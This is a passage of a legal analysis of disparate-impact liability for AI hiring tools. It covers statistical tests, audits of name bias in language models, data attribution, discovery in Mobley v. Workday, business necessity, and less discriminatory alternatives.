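Here p_A and p_B are the two pass rates, n_A and n_B are the numbers of applicants, and p is the pass rate for all applicants. With the filter, p is 270/600, or 0.45, so z is 0.15/0.043, or about 3.5. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about once in 2,000 times. Without the filter, z is about 2.1, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about 4% of the time. The usual cutoff is 5%, which corresponds to a z of 1.96, so both gaps are statistically significant.

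The two tests therefore give different results for the retrained tool. The four-fifths rule measures only the size of the gap, so the same pass rates give the same result for 60 applicants as for 60,000. The z value also depends on the number of applicants. With 40 applicants in group A and 20 in group B, the original pass rates would still give a ratio of 0.70, but z would drop to 1.1. An employer with few applicants can fail the four-fifths rule by chance, and one with many can pass it even when chance doesn't explain the difference in pass rates.

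The Uniform Guidelines allow for both situations, but courts tend to give more weight to significance. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court referred to gaps of more than "two or three standard deviations", and 2.1 is barely above the lower figure. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), more than 98% of Black police officers and more than 99% of white officers had passed a drug test. The First Circuit held that officers could rely on the statistically significant difference even though the ratio was close to 1. On that view, removing the filter would not have protected the tool from a claim.

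The filter accounts for 6 points of the 15-point gap. The applicants would stress that the tool passes the four-fifths rule only without the filter. The developer would answer that if both groups had started at 50%, a 6-point drop for one would have left a ratio of 0.88, so the filter alone would not have failed the rule. The rule can't settle this dispute, because the EEOC designed it to assess whole selection procedures, not shares of a gap. The statute's wording favors the applicants, because it doesn't say that a practice must be the only cause.

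They would still need to show that the 6 points are real. Both versions scored the same people, so the natural test compares how many people went from failing to passing with how many went the other way. If 12 people in group B gained a pass and nobody lost one, chance is an unlikely explanation. If 36 gained and 24 lost, the net change is still 12, but it could easily be noise because so many results moved in both directions. Two training runs on identical data also produce slightly different models, so a careful expert would train several models on each version of the data and compare the averages.

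### What audits of ranking models have found

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), the largest recent audit, tested 14 language models on pairs of fictitious applicants for 6,006 real entry-level job postings. The two profiles in each pair had the same education and work history and differed only in name. Each model acted as a hiring manager and answered "yes" or "no" to a phone screen. Every model judged 24,024 pairs with distinctively Black and white names, and 13 of them also judged 48,048 pairs of men and women.

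The only model from 2023, GPT-3.5-turbo, favored white and male names. None of the models from 2024 or later significantly favored white or male names. Nine of the 13 favored Black names, and ten of the 12 tested on gender favored women. The table gives a few of the results in percentage points.

| Model | Race gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 toward white names | 1.92 toward men |
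| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | 5.80 toward women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 toward Black names | 2.12 toward women |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.67 toward Black names | 0.18 toward women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

Most of these gaps are small. GPT-3.5-turbo gave both applicants the same answer in about 94% of the race pairs. It chose only the white applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443, a difference of 510, or 2.12% of all race pairs. With samples this large, even a gap well under one percentage point is statistically significant, and the two legal tests disagree in that situation.

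A gap in points is also little guide to the impact ratio unless the overall callback rate is known. Gao and colleagues cite a classic field experiment in which real employers called back applicants with white-sounding names 50% more often. Few applicants of either race got a call, so the gap was only 3.2 points, but the ratio was about 0.67. If a model approved half of all applicants, the same 3.2 points would give a ratio of about 0.94.

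These results make it less convincing that biased web text alone explains the disparity. Gao and colleagues suggest that earlier models reproduced patterns in their pretraining data and that later post-training reversed them. This is plausible, but an audit of finished models cannot show which stage was responsible. The panel also includes no models released after April 2026 and leaves out today's leading ones.

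More importantly, an audit that changes only the name tests whether a model treats otherwise identical applicants differently, which is closer to disparate treatment. The applicants in the invented case write their answers in a dialect that the model may understand less well, so a tool could pass the audit and still mark them down.

Another audit, *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), found contrary evidence by varying the wording of job postings given to six downloadable models. "Agentic" language, meaning words associated with drive and assertiveness, lowered the models' recommendation scores for women, and "communal" language partly reversed the penalty. The effect size was 0.31 on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means complete separation. Coded exclusionary language lowered the scores of non-white candidates much more, with effect sizes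 of 0.65 to 0.76.

According to a further experiment in the same work, the main cause was an explicit label giving the candidate's demographic group. Real applications seldom carry one, so the effect in practice may be smaller. A developer could still use the finding about wording to argue that the employer's posting caused the disparity. The applicants might answer that a well-trained model wouldn't react to the posting in that way. Both could be right, since the disparity could depend on both the posting's wording and the model's training.

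The contrast between the two audits shows how much the results depend on what the auditor varies. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) reports that the effects of audit design are comparable in size to demographic bias. A plaintiff's expert should therefore test the tool the employer used, with the employer's postings and settings, because results from the same underlying model with a different prompt may not carry over.

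Models that favor women or Black applicants also create legal risk. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that Title VII protects members of majority and minority groups on the same terms. That case concerned intentional discrimination, but the Office of Legal Counsel argues that the same reasoning covers disparate impact. A white or male applicant would face the same difficulty tracing a disparity to a data choice.

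### Substitutes for full retraining

Retraining a large commercial model without one filter would give the most direct proof that the filter caused the disparity, but few organisations besides the developer could afford it. The developer would also have to repeat the post-training, and the vendor would have to redo its own adaptation, so experts will look for a cheaper method.

The obvious substitute is to train a pair of small models that differ only in the filter, as in the ablations on pretraining data. Such a pair can show that the filter can affect rankings and suggest the direction of the effect. It is weaker evidence of how much the filter affected a model a hundred times larger. In Gao and colleagues' audit, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 favored Black names by 3.01 points, the largest race gap in the audit, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 had no clear gap. The two models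 differ in version as well as size, but an expert who had tested only the small one would have been badly wrong about the large one. Pairs at several sizes would be more persuasive, especially if the filter's effect stayed steady or grew with size.

An expert could also train the finished model further on the removed pages and then repeat the post-training. This method uses the model that ranked the applicants, but it tests whether adding the text late helps, and including it from the start might have had a different effect.

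Data attribution avoids most of the training. It estimates, from the finished model, how an output would change if a particular document had counted for a little more or less. The best-known version uses influence functions, a statistical technique that Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied to modern machine learning in 2017:

influence of document d on score s ≈ −∇s · H⁻¹ · ∇L(d)

The term ∇L(d) describes how the model's error on the document changes as its parameters change, and ∇s does the same for the applicant's score. H describes how sharply the total training error curves around the finished model, which determines how far the parameters would move. An expert could apply the formula to each removed document and add up the results to estimate the filter's effect on each applicant.

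That sum is much less reliable than a retrained model. The formula describes a very small change in the weight of one document, but a word list can remove millions of pages at once, and the combined effect may differ from the sum of the individual effects. The formula also assumes that training reached a stable minimum, and developers of large models usually stop earlier. H is far too large to compute exactly, so researchers approximate it. They have done this for models with tens of billions of parameters, but when others have compared influence estimates for deep networks with actual retraining, the estimates have often matched poorly. Post-training also complicates the estimate because it changes the parameters after the model has been trained on the web text.

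There is also a practical obstacle, because attribution tools usually search the documents a model was trained on, and the applicants care about pages the filter removed. The calculation still works for those pages, but only if someone kept them or can recover them by rerunning the filter on the original collection.

Attribution is best used to decide what to test. A developer with dozens of filters could use it to pick two or three for a proper ablation. Federal judges ask whether an expert's method can be tested and how often it is wrong. An expert could answer those questions by checking the attribution estimates against retrained models of moderate size, but not by running the formula alone.

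### Who holds the evidence

All these methods need information that applicants do not have. In a federal lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents that the other controls, unless a privilege protects them. But on May 29, 2026, Laurel Beeler, the magistrate judge who handles evidence disputes in *Mobley*, denied the applicants the two things they most wanted: the results of Workday's own bias tests, and data about the people who had applied to its customers.

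According to Favro in *AI Governance*, the bias tests were relevant, though "not the best evidence". But Beeler held that attorney-client privilege covered the data, the code and the results. The applicants argued that privilege protects communications with lawyers, not facts, and that engineers had written the code. They also argued that Workday had waived privilege by advertising its bias testing in a public fact sheet.

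Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed* explains why they lost. Beeler relied on an earlier case holding that the raw data behind a statistical analysis is not privileged, but that a lawyer's choices about what to compile and how to analyse it can be. Workday's lawyers had selected the test data themselves in order to give legal advice, and the company had not sent the results to any regulator. Mentioning the tests in a fact sheet was not a waiver, because Workday had not used them in the lawsuit to argue that its tools are fair. Judge Lin upheld the ruling on June 24. (PYMNTS reports that Workday did have to produce the historical data behind its bias audits, but the more detailed accounts mention no such order.)

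The applicant data was unavailable from Workday for a different reason. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) notes that customers own their content under Workday's standard contract, and Beeler found that Workday had no legal right to obtain the data on demand. The applicants must therefore subpoena the employers. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that some subpoenaed employers replied that the applicants should ask Workday.

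The applicants caused some of the delay. In January 2026, Judge Lin noted in the *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California) that their lawyers had held Workday's customer list since October 2025 but had sent no subpoenas. Other evidence may not exist. When the applicants asked for the group membership of people in Workday's evaluation data, the company replied that no such data existed, and Beeler accepted this in her discovery order of May 19, 2025.

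Beeler ordered Workday to hand over its own workforce reports because the company uses the same AI tools to hire its staff, and the reports bear on whether it knew of possible disparities. The reports include the annual counts by race and sex that the EEOC proposed in July to stop collecting.

The ruling did not concern training data. Favro suggests that a company might claim privilege over training data too if lawyers direct the process, but this seems doubtful for ordinary curation, because engineers filter web pages for a business purpose, to build a product. The claim would be stronger for an ablation that lawyers commissioned to find out whether a filter disadvantages anyone, because it would closely resemble Workday's bias tests. The developer could therefore most easily withhold the experiment that would be most useful to the applicants.

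Applicants can prove causation more easily when the developer has published its model and filters, because they can download both, rerun the filters on public web archives and train small models of their own. A developer that is open about its data therefore makes it easier to sue, although publishing a model's weights also makes the developer a less likely defendant.

### Training data in complaints and settlements

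So far, allegations about training data in real cases have concerned records of earlier decisions, not web text. Mobley alleges in his complaint that one Workday tool learned only from a company's existing employees, which would lead it to favor applicants who resemble them. He also alleges that the tool could detect that an employer disfavors members of a protected group and then recommend fewer of them. The connection between data and decision is much more direct here than in the invented case, because the data describes the same kind of decision that the tool makes.

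In a related allegation, Massachusetts claimed that Earnest, the student-loan company that settled in July 2025, trained its models on "arbitrary, discretionary human decisions" (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025).

According to the settlement itself, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, Earnest's staff chose the variables and weights for its refinancing model. Until September 2017, the model used the average default rate at an applicant's college. The attorney general alleged that the staff had no firm procedure for deciding whether a variable predicted default, and that Earnest later designed a second model, for new student loans, partly or wholly to replicate the first one's decisions. If so, the first model's decisions, which reflected a questionable choice of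 variables, became the training target for the second.

The allegations include no approval rates, impact ratios or estimates of how much of the gap came from any one choice. Massachusetts could allege without these figures that Earnest had failed to manage its risks. It relied on a state law against unfair and deceptive business practices, and treated the failure to test the models for disparate impact as itself a violation. Earnest denied the allegations and no court ruled on them, so it is uncertain whether a court would accept that approach.

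Metrey (2025), in *No AI Law?*, reads the Earnest settlement as a guide to what regulators expect of automated lending. Earnest must test its underwriting models every year, keep records of its automated decisions for four years, and maintain an inventory of the data it uses to train and test each model. A later plaintiff or regulator could use such an inventory to identify which data choices to examine, but would need an experiment to show what any of them caused.

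## Business necessity as a defence of a value choice

Suppose the applicants prove that the word-list filter caused their group's 6-point loss in the worked example. The developer can still win by justifying the filter, and it has a respectable reason, since few customers want a model that produces obscenities. But Title VII is more specific and requires the practice to be "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Congress defined neither part of that phrase, and courts have required anything from careful statistics to a plausible explanation.

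### What employers have had to prove

In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court considered a North Carolina paper mill that gave applicants for skilled jobs two tests of general ability. Shortly before trial, the mill hired a psychologist to run a validation study, which checks whether people who score higher on a test also do the job better. The psychologist compared workers' scores with how their supervisors ranked them. The Court held that an employer must show, by professionally acceptable methods, that a test is "predictive of or significantly correlated with important elements of work behavior".

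The mill's study had four defects. Test scores matched supervisors' rankings of workers in some groups of jobs but not in others. The supervisors had no clear criteria for their rankings. Most of the jobs were near the top of the mill's promotion ladders, although applicants would start near the bottom. The workers in the study were experienced and mostly white, unlike many applicants. *Notes on Albemarle Paper v. Moody and Washington v. Davis* adds that the mill grouped jobs by their closeness on the ladder, without analysing the skills they required. A vendor that tests a ranking tool only on a customer's current staff could easily repeat some of these mistakes.

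*Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977) is a closer parallel to the word list. Alabama required prison guards to be at least 5 feet 2 inches tall and weigh at least 120 pounds, which excluded about 41% of women and less than 1% of men. The state said that guards needed to be strong, which was a legitimate aim, but it had no evidence linking height and weight to the strength the job required, and the Court noted that it could test strength directly. A developer that tries to remove abuse by removing pages that contain certain words is likewise using a crude proxy.

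*Wards Cove* (1989) lowered the standard. A practice had to serve the employer's legitimate goals "in a significant way" but did not have to be essential. An insubstantial justification was still not enough. The 1991 Act required courts to return to the earlier decisions, which had never settled on one formula. *Griggs* itself uses both "business necessity" and a less strict phrase, "manifest relationship" to the job.

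The federal appeals court in Philadelphia has given the strictest reading since then. SEPTA, the city's transit authority, required applicants for its police force to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes. About 12% of women and nearly 60% of men passed. In *Catherine Natsu Lanning v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority* (1999), Judge Mansmann held that a discriminatory cutoff must measure the "minimum qualifications necessary for successful performance of the job". SEPTA had argued in effect that fitter officers are always better. FindLaw's *What Defines Business Necessity in the Discrimination Context* explains that this argument would let an employer set the cutoff high enough to exclude virtually all women.

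Judge Weis, dissenting in *Lanning*, thought employers should have a lighter burden when public safety is at stake, and pointed out that SEPTA's officers patrol alone and on foot. The majority answered that an officer who endangers the public is not doing the job successfully, so its standard already took safety into account.

SEPTA eventually won in the Third Circuit's *Lanning v. S.E. Pennsylvania Transp. Auth* (2002), by which time it had studies of how people performed the job's physical tasks. Between 70% and 90% of those who passed the run met the standards for these tasks, compared with between 5% and 20% of those who failed it. An employer can therefore satisfy the strict test, but only with evidence about the particular job.

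The same court adapted the test in *El v. SEPTA* (2007). Douglas El lost a job driving disabled passengers because of a murder conviction from about 40 years earlier. The court held that a policy on criminal records must accurately separate applicants who pose an unacceptable risk from those who don't. Judge Ambro had reservations about SEPTA's policy but ruled for SEPTA because El had offered no evidence to rebut its experts. Applicants who challenge a filter will need an expert to rebut this defence as well as to prove causation.

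Other courts require less. *Negligent Algorithmic Discrimination* (Páez, 2021) cites earlier research in which plaintiffs won only 19.2% of disparate-impact appeals and 25.1% of trial-court cases, in samples from the early 1980s to the early 2000s. These figures are old, and they don't show how many plaintiffs lost because of the business necessity defence.

### Housing and credit

The Fair Housing Act has no business-necessity clause, so the Supreme Court supplied a defence in *Inclusive Communities* by analogy with Title VII. Defendants may keep a policy if they prove it is "necessary to achieve a valid interest". The housing department's regulation, which it has proposed to remove, requires a "substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory interest".

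Before the 2026 rule removed the effects test, the official commentary on the credit regulation referred to a "legitimate business need". Its example was a minimum income for an overdraft line, which might exclude more women and minority applicants but would probably be lawful if income had a demonstrable relationship to creditworthiness. That standard is easy to meet for anything that predicts repayment. Banks and colleagues describe a lender's model that learns, without using race, that people who shop at certain stores default more often. The lender could show the required relationship even though where people shop partly reflects segregation and inherited wealth.

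Neither version ties the defence to a job, so a developer sued under the housing statute could argue that its own reasons for filtering are a valid interest.

### The dispute over a rational purpose

The Office of Legal Counsel reads Title VII as requiring only a rational business purpose, which would make the defence easier to establish than any of these decisions did. The office argues in part that lawyers have long used "necessary" to mean useful or appropriate, and it cites Supreme Court opinions from 1819 onward that do so. The wording of Title VII gives this argument some support that the office does not mention. The defence requires a practice to be "consistent with" business necessity, while a neighboring subsection refers to a practice "required by" business necessity.

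The office mainly makes a constitutional argument, that a demanding defence pushes employers to make decisions based on race. As an example, it cites the Uniform Guidelines, which list 34 "essential" items for documenting one kind of validation study. Few small employers could produce such a study, and the cost gives them a reason to avoid disparities by any available means.

But this reading has serious problems. It is more lenient than *Wards Cove*, which Congress thought favored employers too much. The office's presumption that common requirements are job-related also covers aptitude tests and high school diplomas, the two requirements that the Supreme Court struck down in *Griggs*. The office replies that the facts of *Griggs* suggested a serious risk of deliberate discrimination. But the lower courts had found no such intent, and the Supreme Court still ruled for the workers.

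The office also relies on *Inclusive Communities* to argue that a practice need only be a "reasonable" way to serve a "valid" interest. In the passage the office cites, "reasonable" describes a measure of job performance, and the next part of the sentence requires proof that a housing policy is necessary. The Court did promise defendants leeway, but the opinion is weak support for a standard that almost any employer could meet.

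The federal government once took the opposite view. In *Albemarle*, the *Brief for the United States and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission* defended using the EEOC's testing guidelines to judge the mill's study. The office now calls the 1978 guidelines that replaced them unlawful. The change doesn't make the new position wrong, but the old one was part of the law Congress returned to in 1991.

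A court could share the office's constitutional worry without going nearly as far as the office does. It could, for instance, accept reasonable evidence of job-relatedness without requiring a full study under the Guidelines. The rest of this section mostly assumes such a standard. The developer would win under the office's version by saying that customers dislike obscenity, but would probably lose under *Lanning* unless it had studied the job.

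### Whose necessity counts

The company in the invented case had no "position in question" when it filtered its web pages. The same filter could improve a ranking of copy editors but worsen a ranking of warehouse workers.

If the applicants challenge the employer's ranking, the developer's reasons hardly matter. A hospital, for example, cannot defend its ranking of nurses by showing that the model's developer wanted to avoid profanity. The employer must show that the ranking predicts job performance, and it can do so without knowing anything about the training data. A tool might therefore pass or fail this test regardless of how carefully the data was filtered.

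If the applicants challenge the filter itself, the wording of the defence fits badly, because the developer had no job in mind. A court might instead ask whether the filter served the developer's own business, but then any filter that helped sell the model would pass. That would be odd, since any liability the developer has under Title VII comes from taking on part of an employer's hiring. A recruiter acting for a hospital couldn't justify a discriminatory test by saying that its other clients like it.

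It would be more sensible to ask whether the filter makes the model better at ranking people for the job at issue. The test would then concern the employer's need, but much of the evidence would come from the developer, which can train a model without the filter and compare the two. No known court decision applies this approach to training data.

The Uniform Guidelines address a simpler form of the problem, in which an employer relies on a test publisher's study instead of doing its own. The employer may do this if the study is sound and job analyses show that workers in its own job and the job studied perform substantially the same major tasks. It must also consider any evidence about whether the test is fair to different groups. The employer remains responsible for the result, and a test's reputation, marketing or wide use cannot replace evidence that the test is valid.

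Under these rules, a vendor's study of call-center workers could support using its tool at a similar call center, but not for hiring accountants. A general-purpose model's high score on a standard exam would support neither use, because the exam doesn't measure how well the model's rankings predict job performance. A vendor that replaced the underlying model would also have to show that its old study still applied to the tool.

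*Applying Old Rules to New Tools* likewise argues that validity should depend on the important functions of the job. But it would replace fixed tests of statistical significance with a judgment about reasonableness, because even a trivial correlation is statistically significant in a very large dataset.

### Whether accuracy is enough

Solon Barocas, then a researcher at Princeton, and the lawyer Andrew Selbst raised a more general worry in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016). They argue that Title VII does little to stop a model that discriminates while predicting well. They summarised the argument for the EEOC in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015), and it has three main steps:

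1. The employer chooses something to predict, such as sales or length of service. If that outcome matters to the job, the choice is legitimate.
2. The model searches past records for anything that correlates with the outcome.
3. The Guidelines accept a statistically significant correlation with job performance as evidence of validity, so a model that works will usually satisfy the defence.

Barocas and Selbst give the example of Evolv, a company that built tools to predict which employees would quit. Evolv found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors, but left it out because neighborhoods are often segregated. An employer that kept it might have had a good business necessity defence.

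Barocas and Selbst are only slightly more hopeful about inaccurate models. If supervisors underrated disabled workers, a model trained on their ratings will repeat the error. A standard validity test will miss the error because it compares the model's predictions with the same unfair ratings. They think that only a requirement like the one in *Lanning* would reliably exclude such models, and that it would nearly end the use of data mining in hiring.

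This argument carries over only partly to a general-purpose model. Barocas and Selbst were writing about models fitted to records of employees' performance. A language model that ranks résumés on request may never have been trained on a measure of performance in that job. The employer would then have no correlation from the training to cite. It would have to run a study, which might show that the ranking predicts very little. If a vendor trained the model further on an employer's performance records, the argument would apply again.

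Pauline Kim (2017), in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work*, agrees that the defence is circular if correlation alone satisfies it. Any competently built model correlates with something, so requiring only a correlation would exclude none of them. The written tests in cases like *Griggs* and *Albemarle* at least rested on theories about ability that experts could examine. Data mining may instead find that workers who install their own web browser stay longer in their jobs, without anyone knowing why.

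Kim distinguishes four sources of harm: deliberate discrimination, errors in individual records, statistical bias from poor data or design, and existing inequality that an accurate model reproduces. All four can produce what Kim calls "classification bias", in which a system for sorting workers worsens inequality by race, sex or another protected trait. Kim argues that Title VII already forbids this directly, since a separate provision bars employers from classifying workers in ways that deprive them of opportunities because of a protected trait.

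On Kim's account, the employer would have to prove that the model is statistically valid and "substantively meaningful". It would also have to show that problems in the data or design were not distorting the results, and it couldn't rely on a correlation if nobody could interpret the model. Kim puts this burden on employers because they have better access to the model than applicants do. Kim leaves open whether vendors should be liable too, but expects employers at risk of liability to press vendors for fairer tools.

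*Incomprehensible Discrimination*, a reply to Barocas and Selbst written as an imaginary court's opinion, reaches a similar result. The court requires the employer to explain why its model's scores relate to job performance, not just show that they do.

The requirement to explain the model is the weaker part of Kim's proposal. Nobody can yet fully explain how a large language model reaches a ranking, so the requirement would exclude nearly all such models, including any that were fairer than the recruiters they replaced. The requirement to rule out bad data is easier to defend, and it applies directly to the word list. A collection that has lost much of one group's writing is an unrepresentative sample, and overall accuracy can hide the consequences.

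The earlier example, in which the tool passed 50% of group A and 35% of group B, shows how. Suppose, unrealistically, that the employer had hired all 600 applicants for a trial and that exactly half of each group did the job well.

| Applicants | Good workers passed | Poor workers passed | Correlation (φ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 140 of 200 (70%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.40 |
| Group B | 40 of 100 (40%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 0.10 |
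| Everyone | 180 of 300 (60%) | 90 of 300 (30%) | 0.30 |

The last column measures how closely passing goes with doing the job well, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one:

φ = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

Here a and b are the numbers of good workers who passed and failed, and c and d are the numbers of poor workers who passed and failed. Across both groups, φ is (180 × 210 − 120 × 90) / √(300 × 300 × 270 × 330), or about 0.30. That correlation is highly significant with 600 people, and an employer could present it as a successful validation. For group B alone, the correlation is about 0.10, which isn't statistically significant with 200 people. The tool rejects 60% of group B's good workers and only 30% of group A's.

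The Guidelines would treat this as a sign of unfairness, because group B scores lower without performing worse. In practice, the employer would see only the people it hired, so it would know little about the good workers it had turned away.

In *Modernizing Fair Lending*, Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2024) argue that credit law has a similar gap, because regulators have concentrated on unequal approval and interest rates and overlooked whether a lender's model is equally accurate for different groups. This is especially relevant to filtering, since a model trained on little of a group's writing may judge that group less accurately.

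### Four reasons for a curation choice

Developers commonly give four kinds of reason for filtering or weighting their data. Under the same standard in hiring, a choice made for any of these reasons would have to improve the ranking's prediction of job performance or prevent a real harm in the employer's business. The defence could not rely on an average that hides poor predictions for one group.

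Removing abusive language is a sound aim for a chatbot, and the word list did reduce toxic output in the ablations by Longpre and colleagues. But a ranking tool that only produces scores writes no text that could be abusive, so the developer would need to show that the filter improves the scores, perhaps by making the model less hostile to some applicants. If the tool also interviews people, cleaner language does serve the employer. The developer should then compare the rate of abusive replies with and without the filter after post-training, because the filter adds nothing if post-training removes the abuse by itself. Most of the pages the C4 list removed were not largely sexual, which also makes the filter resemble Alabama's height rule, a rough measure for a legitimate purpose.

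Raising text quality has the best chance of being job-related. A model that understands language better may judge written answers better, and Longpre and colleagues found that a quality classifier improved most question answering. But that finding doesn't show that the model would choose workers better. In *Griggs*, the employer's general belief that its requirements would improve the workforce was not enough. The developer would need to show that rankings from the filtered model predict job performance better, including for people who write in the dialect that the filter tends to remove. The answer could depend on the job. Skill in standard written English is relevant to copy editing, but a tool that marks down dialect in applications for warehouse work is probably measuring something the job doesn't require.

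Removing dangerous technical knowledge, such as instructions for making weapons, has the strongest purpose but the weakest connection to a job. The *Deep Ignorance* experiments support the claim that filtering can build safeguards into a model. The developer could add tests of how much the model helps a would-be attacker with and without the filter, and a count of the harmless pages the filter removes. Judge Weis's dissent doesn't help the developer here, because Weis was concerned with officers who might fail to protect the public, and ranking accountants with an unfiltered model doesn't make the accountants dangerous.

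The developer's best argument is that it trains one model for everybody and can't leave the dangerous material in for employers alone. This is a persuasive reason to treat public safety as a business need, even under a fairly strict standard, although the words "for the position in question" are an obstacle. The problem may seldom arise, because there is no obvious reason why a filter aimed narrowly at weapons would lower one group's rankings. A broad filter that also removed ordinary chemistry or biology could make the model worse at judging scientists, and the developer would have to justify that breadth separately.

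Promoting a moral or political outlook is the hardest purpose to defend. Suppose a developer gives extra weight to writing it considers humane or patriotic, and the model ranks job applicants of one religion lower. The developer would have to show that the outlook helps identify better workers, which is hard to imagine for most jobs. Evidence that the model expresses the outlook would show only that the weighting worked. Courtesy is also a value, and an employer might reasonably select for it, but the employer would need evidence that its tool predicts courtesy.

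Values therefore have a legitimate place in deciding what counts as good work. Barocas and Selbst stress that a "good" employee has no neutral definition and that different reasonable definitions can affect groups differently. Courts usually leave the definition to employers. But the developer of a general-purpose model chooses the values its model will reflect before any employer has defined the job, and an employer may not know that the developer made this choice.

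Whether sincerity alone should be enough depends on the purpose of disparate-impact law. If the law exists to uncover hidden prejudice, as the Office of Legal Counsel maintains, an honest reason unrelated to race is most of what a defendant needs to answer the claim. A company that shows its customers want a model with a certain outlook would probably satisfy the office. But the office says that creating a racially diverse workplace cannot count as a business necessity, however sincere the employer is.

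The Supreme Court said in *Griggs* that the law is also concerned with consequences, so sincerely holding a value is not a defence. *Griggs* is still the law, and Congress built the 1991 Act on it. A developer that relies on a value should therefore expect to need evidence that its choice of data serves the job. Under the housing statute, which doesn't mention jobs, a court might accept a developer's values as a valid interest more readily, but the developer would still have to prove that its filter was necessary to serve those values.

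## Other ways of curating the data as less discriminatory alternatives

Even if the developer proves that its word list serves a real need, the applicants can win by showing that another way of preparing the data would serve that need and harm their group less. For example, the developer could drop the list or replace it with a classifier that reads whole sentences. But King and Wang, in *Artificial Intelligence as a Less Discriminatory Alternative*, reviewed nearly sixty years of Title VII litigation and found only a handful of cases that reached this step, and none in which the plaintiff ultimately won. They blame plaintiffs' lack of data, money and expertise.

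### What the applicants have to prove

At this third step of the Title VII test, the applicants must show that the alternative was available, that it would serve the employer's need about as well and reduce the disparity, and that the employer refused it. Courts want evidence on each point. In *Gillespie v. Wisconsin* (1985), unsuccessful applicants for state personnel jobs suggested that a multiple-choice test or a shorter essay exam could have replaced the state's written test. They had no supporting data, and the court would not accept a "bare assertion". In *Contreras v. City of Los Angeles* (1981), Hispanic auditors had evidence that candidates with Spanish surnames did better in oral interviews, but they lost because they had not shown that interviews would meet the city's requirement to hire on merit. King and Wang discuss both cases as examples of a fruitless search for alternatives.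 Both cases predate Congress's cutoff date of June 4, 1989, so they count for more than their age suggests. Applicants who only asserted that better filters exist would probably lose for the same reason as the plaintiffs in *Gillespie*.

Courts disagree about how effective the alternative must be. In *Watson*, Justice O'Connor wrote that it must be "equally as effective" as the challenged practice and that cost is relevant, but only three other justices joined that part of the opinion. A majority adopted the same standard a year later in *Wards Cove*, one day after the cutoff Congress later set for the case law that governs this question. Some lower courts still require an equally effective alternative, and others accept a comparable one. Black and colleagues think "comparable" is the better reading because Congress rejected the reasoning of *Wards Cove*. The Office of Legal Counsel thinks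 the alternative must be equally effective.

The decisions on cost also conflict. In *Clady v. County of Los Angeles* (1985), Black and Hispanic applicants for firefighting jobs proposed returning to the county's 1970s hiring procedure. The county's fire chief testified that recruits from those years were equally competent. The Ninth Circuit still ruled for the county, partly because its newer procedure was more cost-efficient. The Fourth Circuit had held in *Robinson v. Lorillard* (1971) that an employer cannot justify an unlawful practice by the expense of changing it. In the same year, the EEOC suggested that the expense an employer should reasonably bear rises in proportion to the disparity.

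Housing rules have shifted even more. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) notes that the housing department's 2020 rule excluded alternatives with "materially greater costs". Its 2023 rule said that an alternative would not fail simply because it cost somewhat more.

Courts have not settled when an employer "refuses" an alternative. The Seventh Circuit suggested in *Allen v. City of Chicago* (2003) that plaintiffs must give the employer a chance to adopt it. In *Adams v. City of Chicago* (2006), the same court rejected a proposed alternative, promoting some police officers on merit, because the city had no process ready for judging merit when it made the promotions. The First Circuit was more generous to plaintiffs in a second appeal in *Jones v. City of Boston* (2016), the police drug-testing case, where it let the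 officers try to prove that the department had refused to add follow-up urine tests to its hair test.

### Model multiplicity and the duty to search

Machine learning gives plaintiffs a new argument because of model multiplicity, which means that many models can perform equally well but treat people differently. Suppose two hiring tools each misjudge 20 of 100 applicants, but not the same 20. If the first tool's mistakes are mostly rejections of good workers from one group, and the second tool's mistakes are spread evenly across groups, the tools are equally accurate but have unequal effects.

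Small chance variations in training, such as the random order of the examples, can produce such differences. The argument requires that the model make some errors, because a model that is already as accurate as the data allow has few to redistribute.

*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) argues that a developer's chosen model is not "necessary" if the developer could have found an equally accurate and fairer one with reasonable effort. The paper would therefore make a reasonable search part of the business necessity defence. The company would have to obtain or infer people's group membership, test for disparities before and after deployment, record why it stopped searching, and have a procedure for adopting any fairer model it found. It could not justify keeping a worse model by citing the money already spent on it. Even if the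 company met these requirements, the plaintiff could still win by finding an alternative the company had missed.

No court has adopted the duty, and the 1991 Act is an obstacle because it puts the burden of demonstrating an alternative on the plaintiff. Later cases provide some support, however. In *Bradley v. Pizzaco of Nebraska* (1993), the Eighth Circuit considered a pizza company's ban on beards, which excluded many Black men with a skin condition that makes shaving painful or impossible. The court required the company to prove that no effective alternative with a smaller impact existed, and found that a medical exception would have worked. It took the same approach in 2006. Some courts could therefore come to recognize the duty, though it is far from the Office of Legal Counsel's reading.

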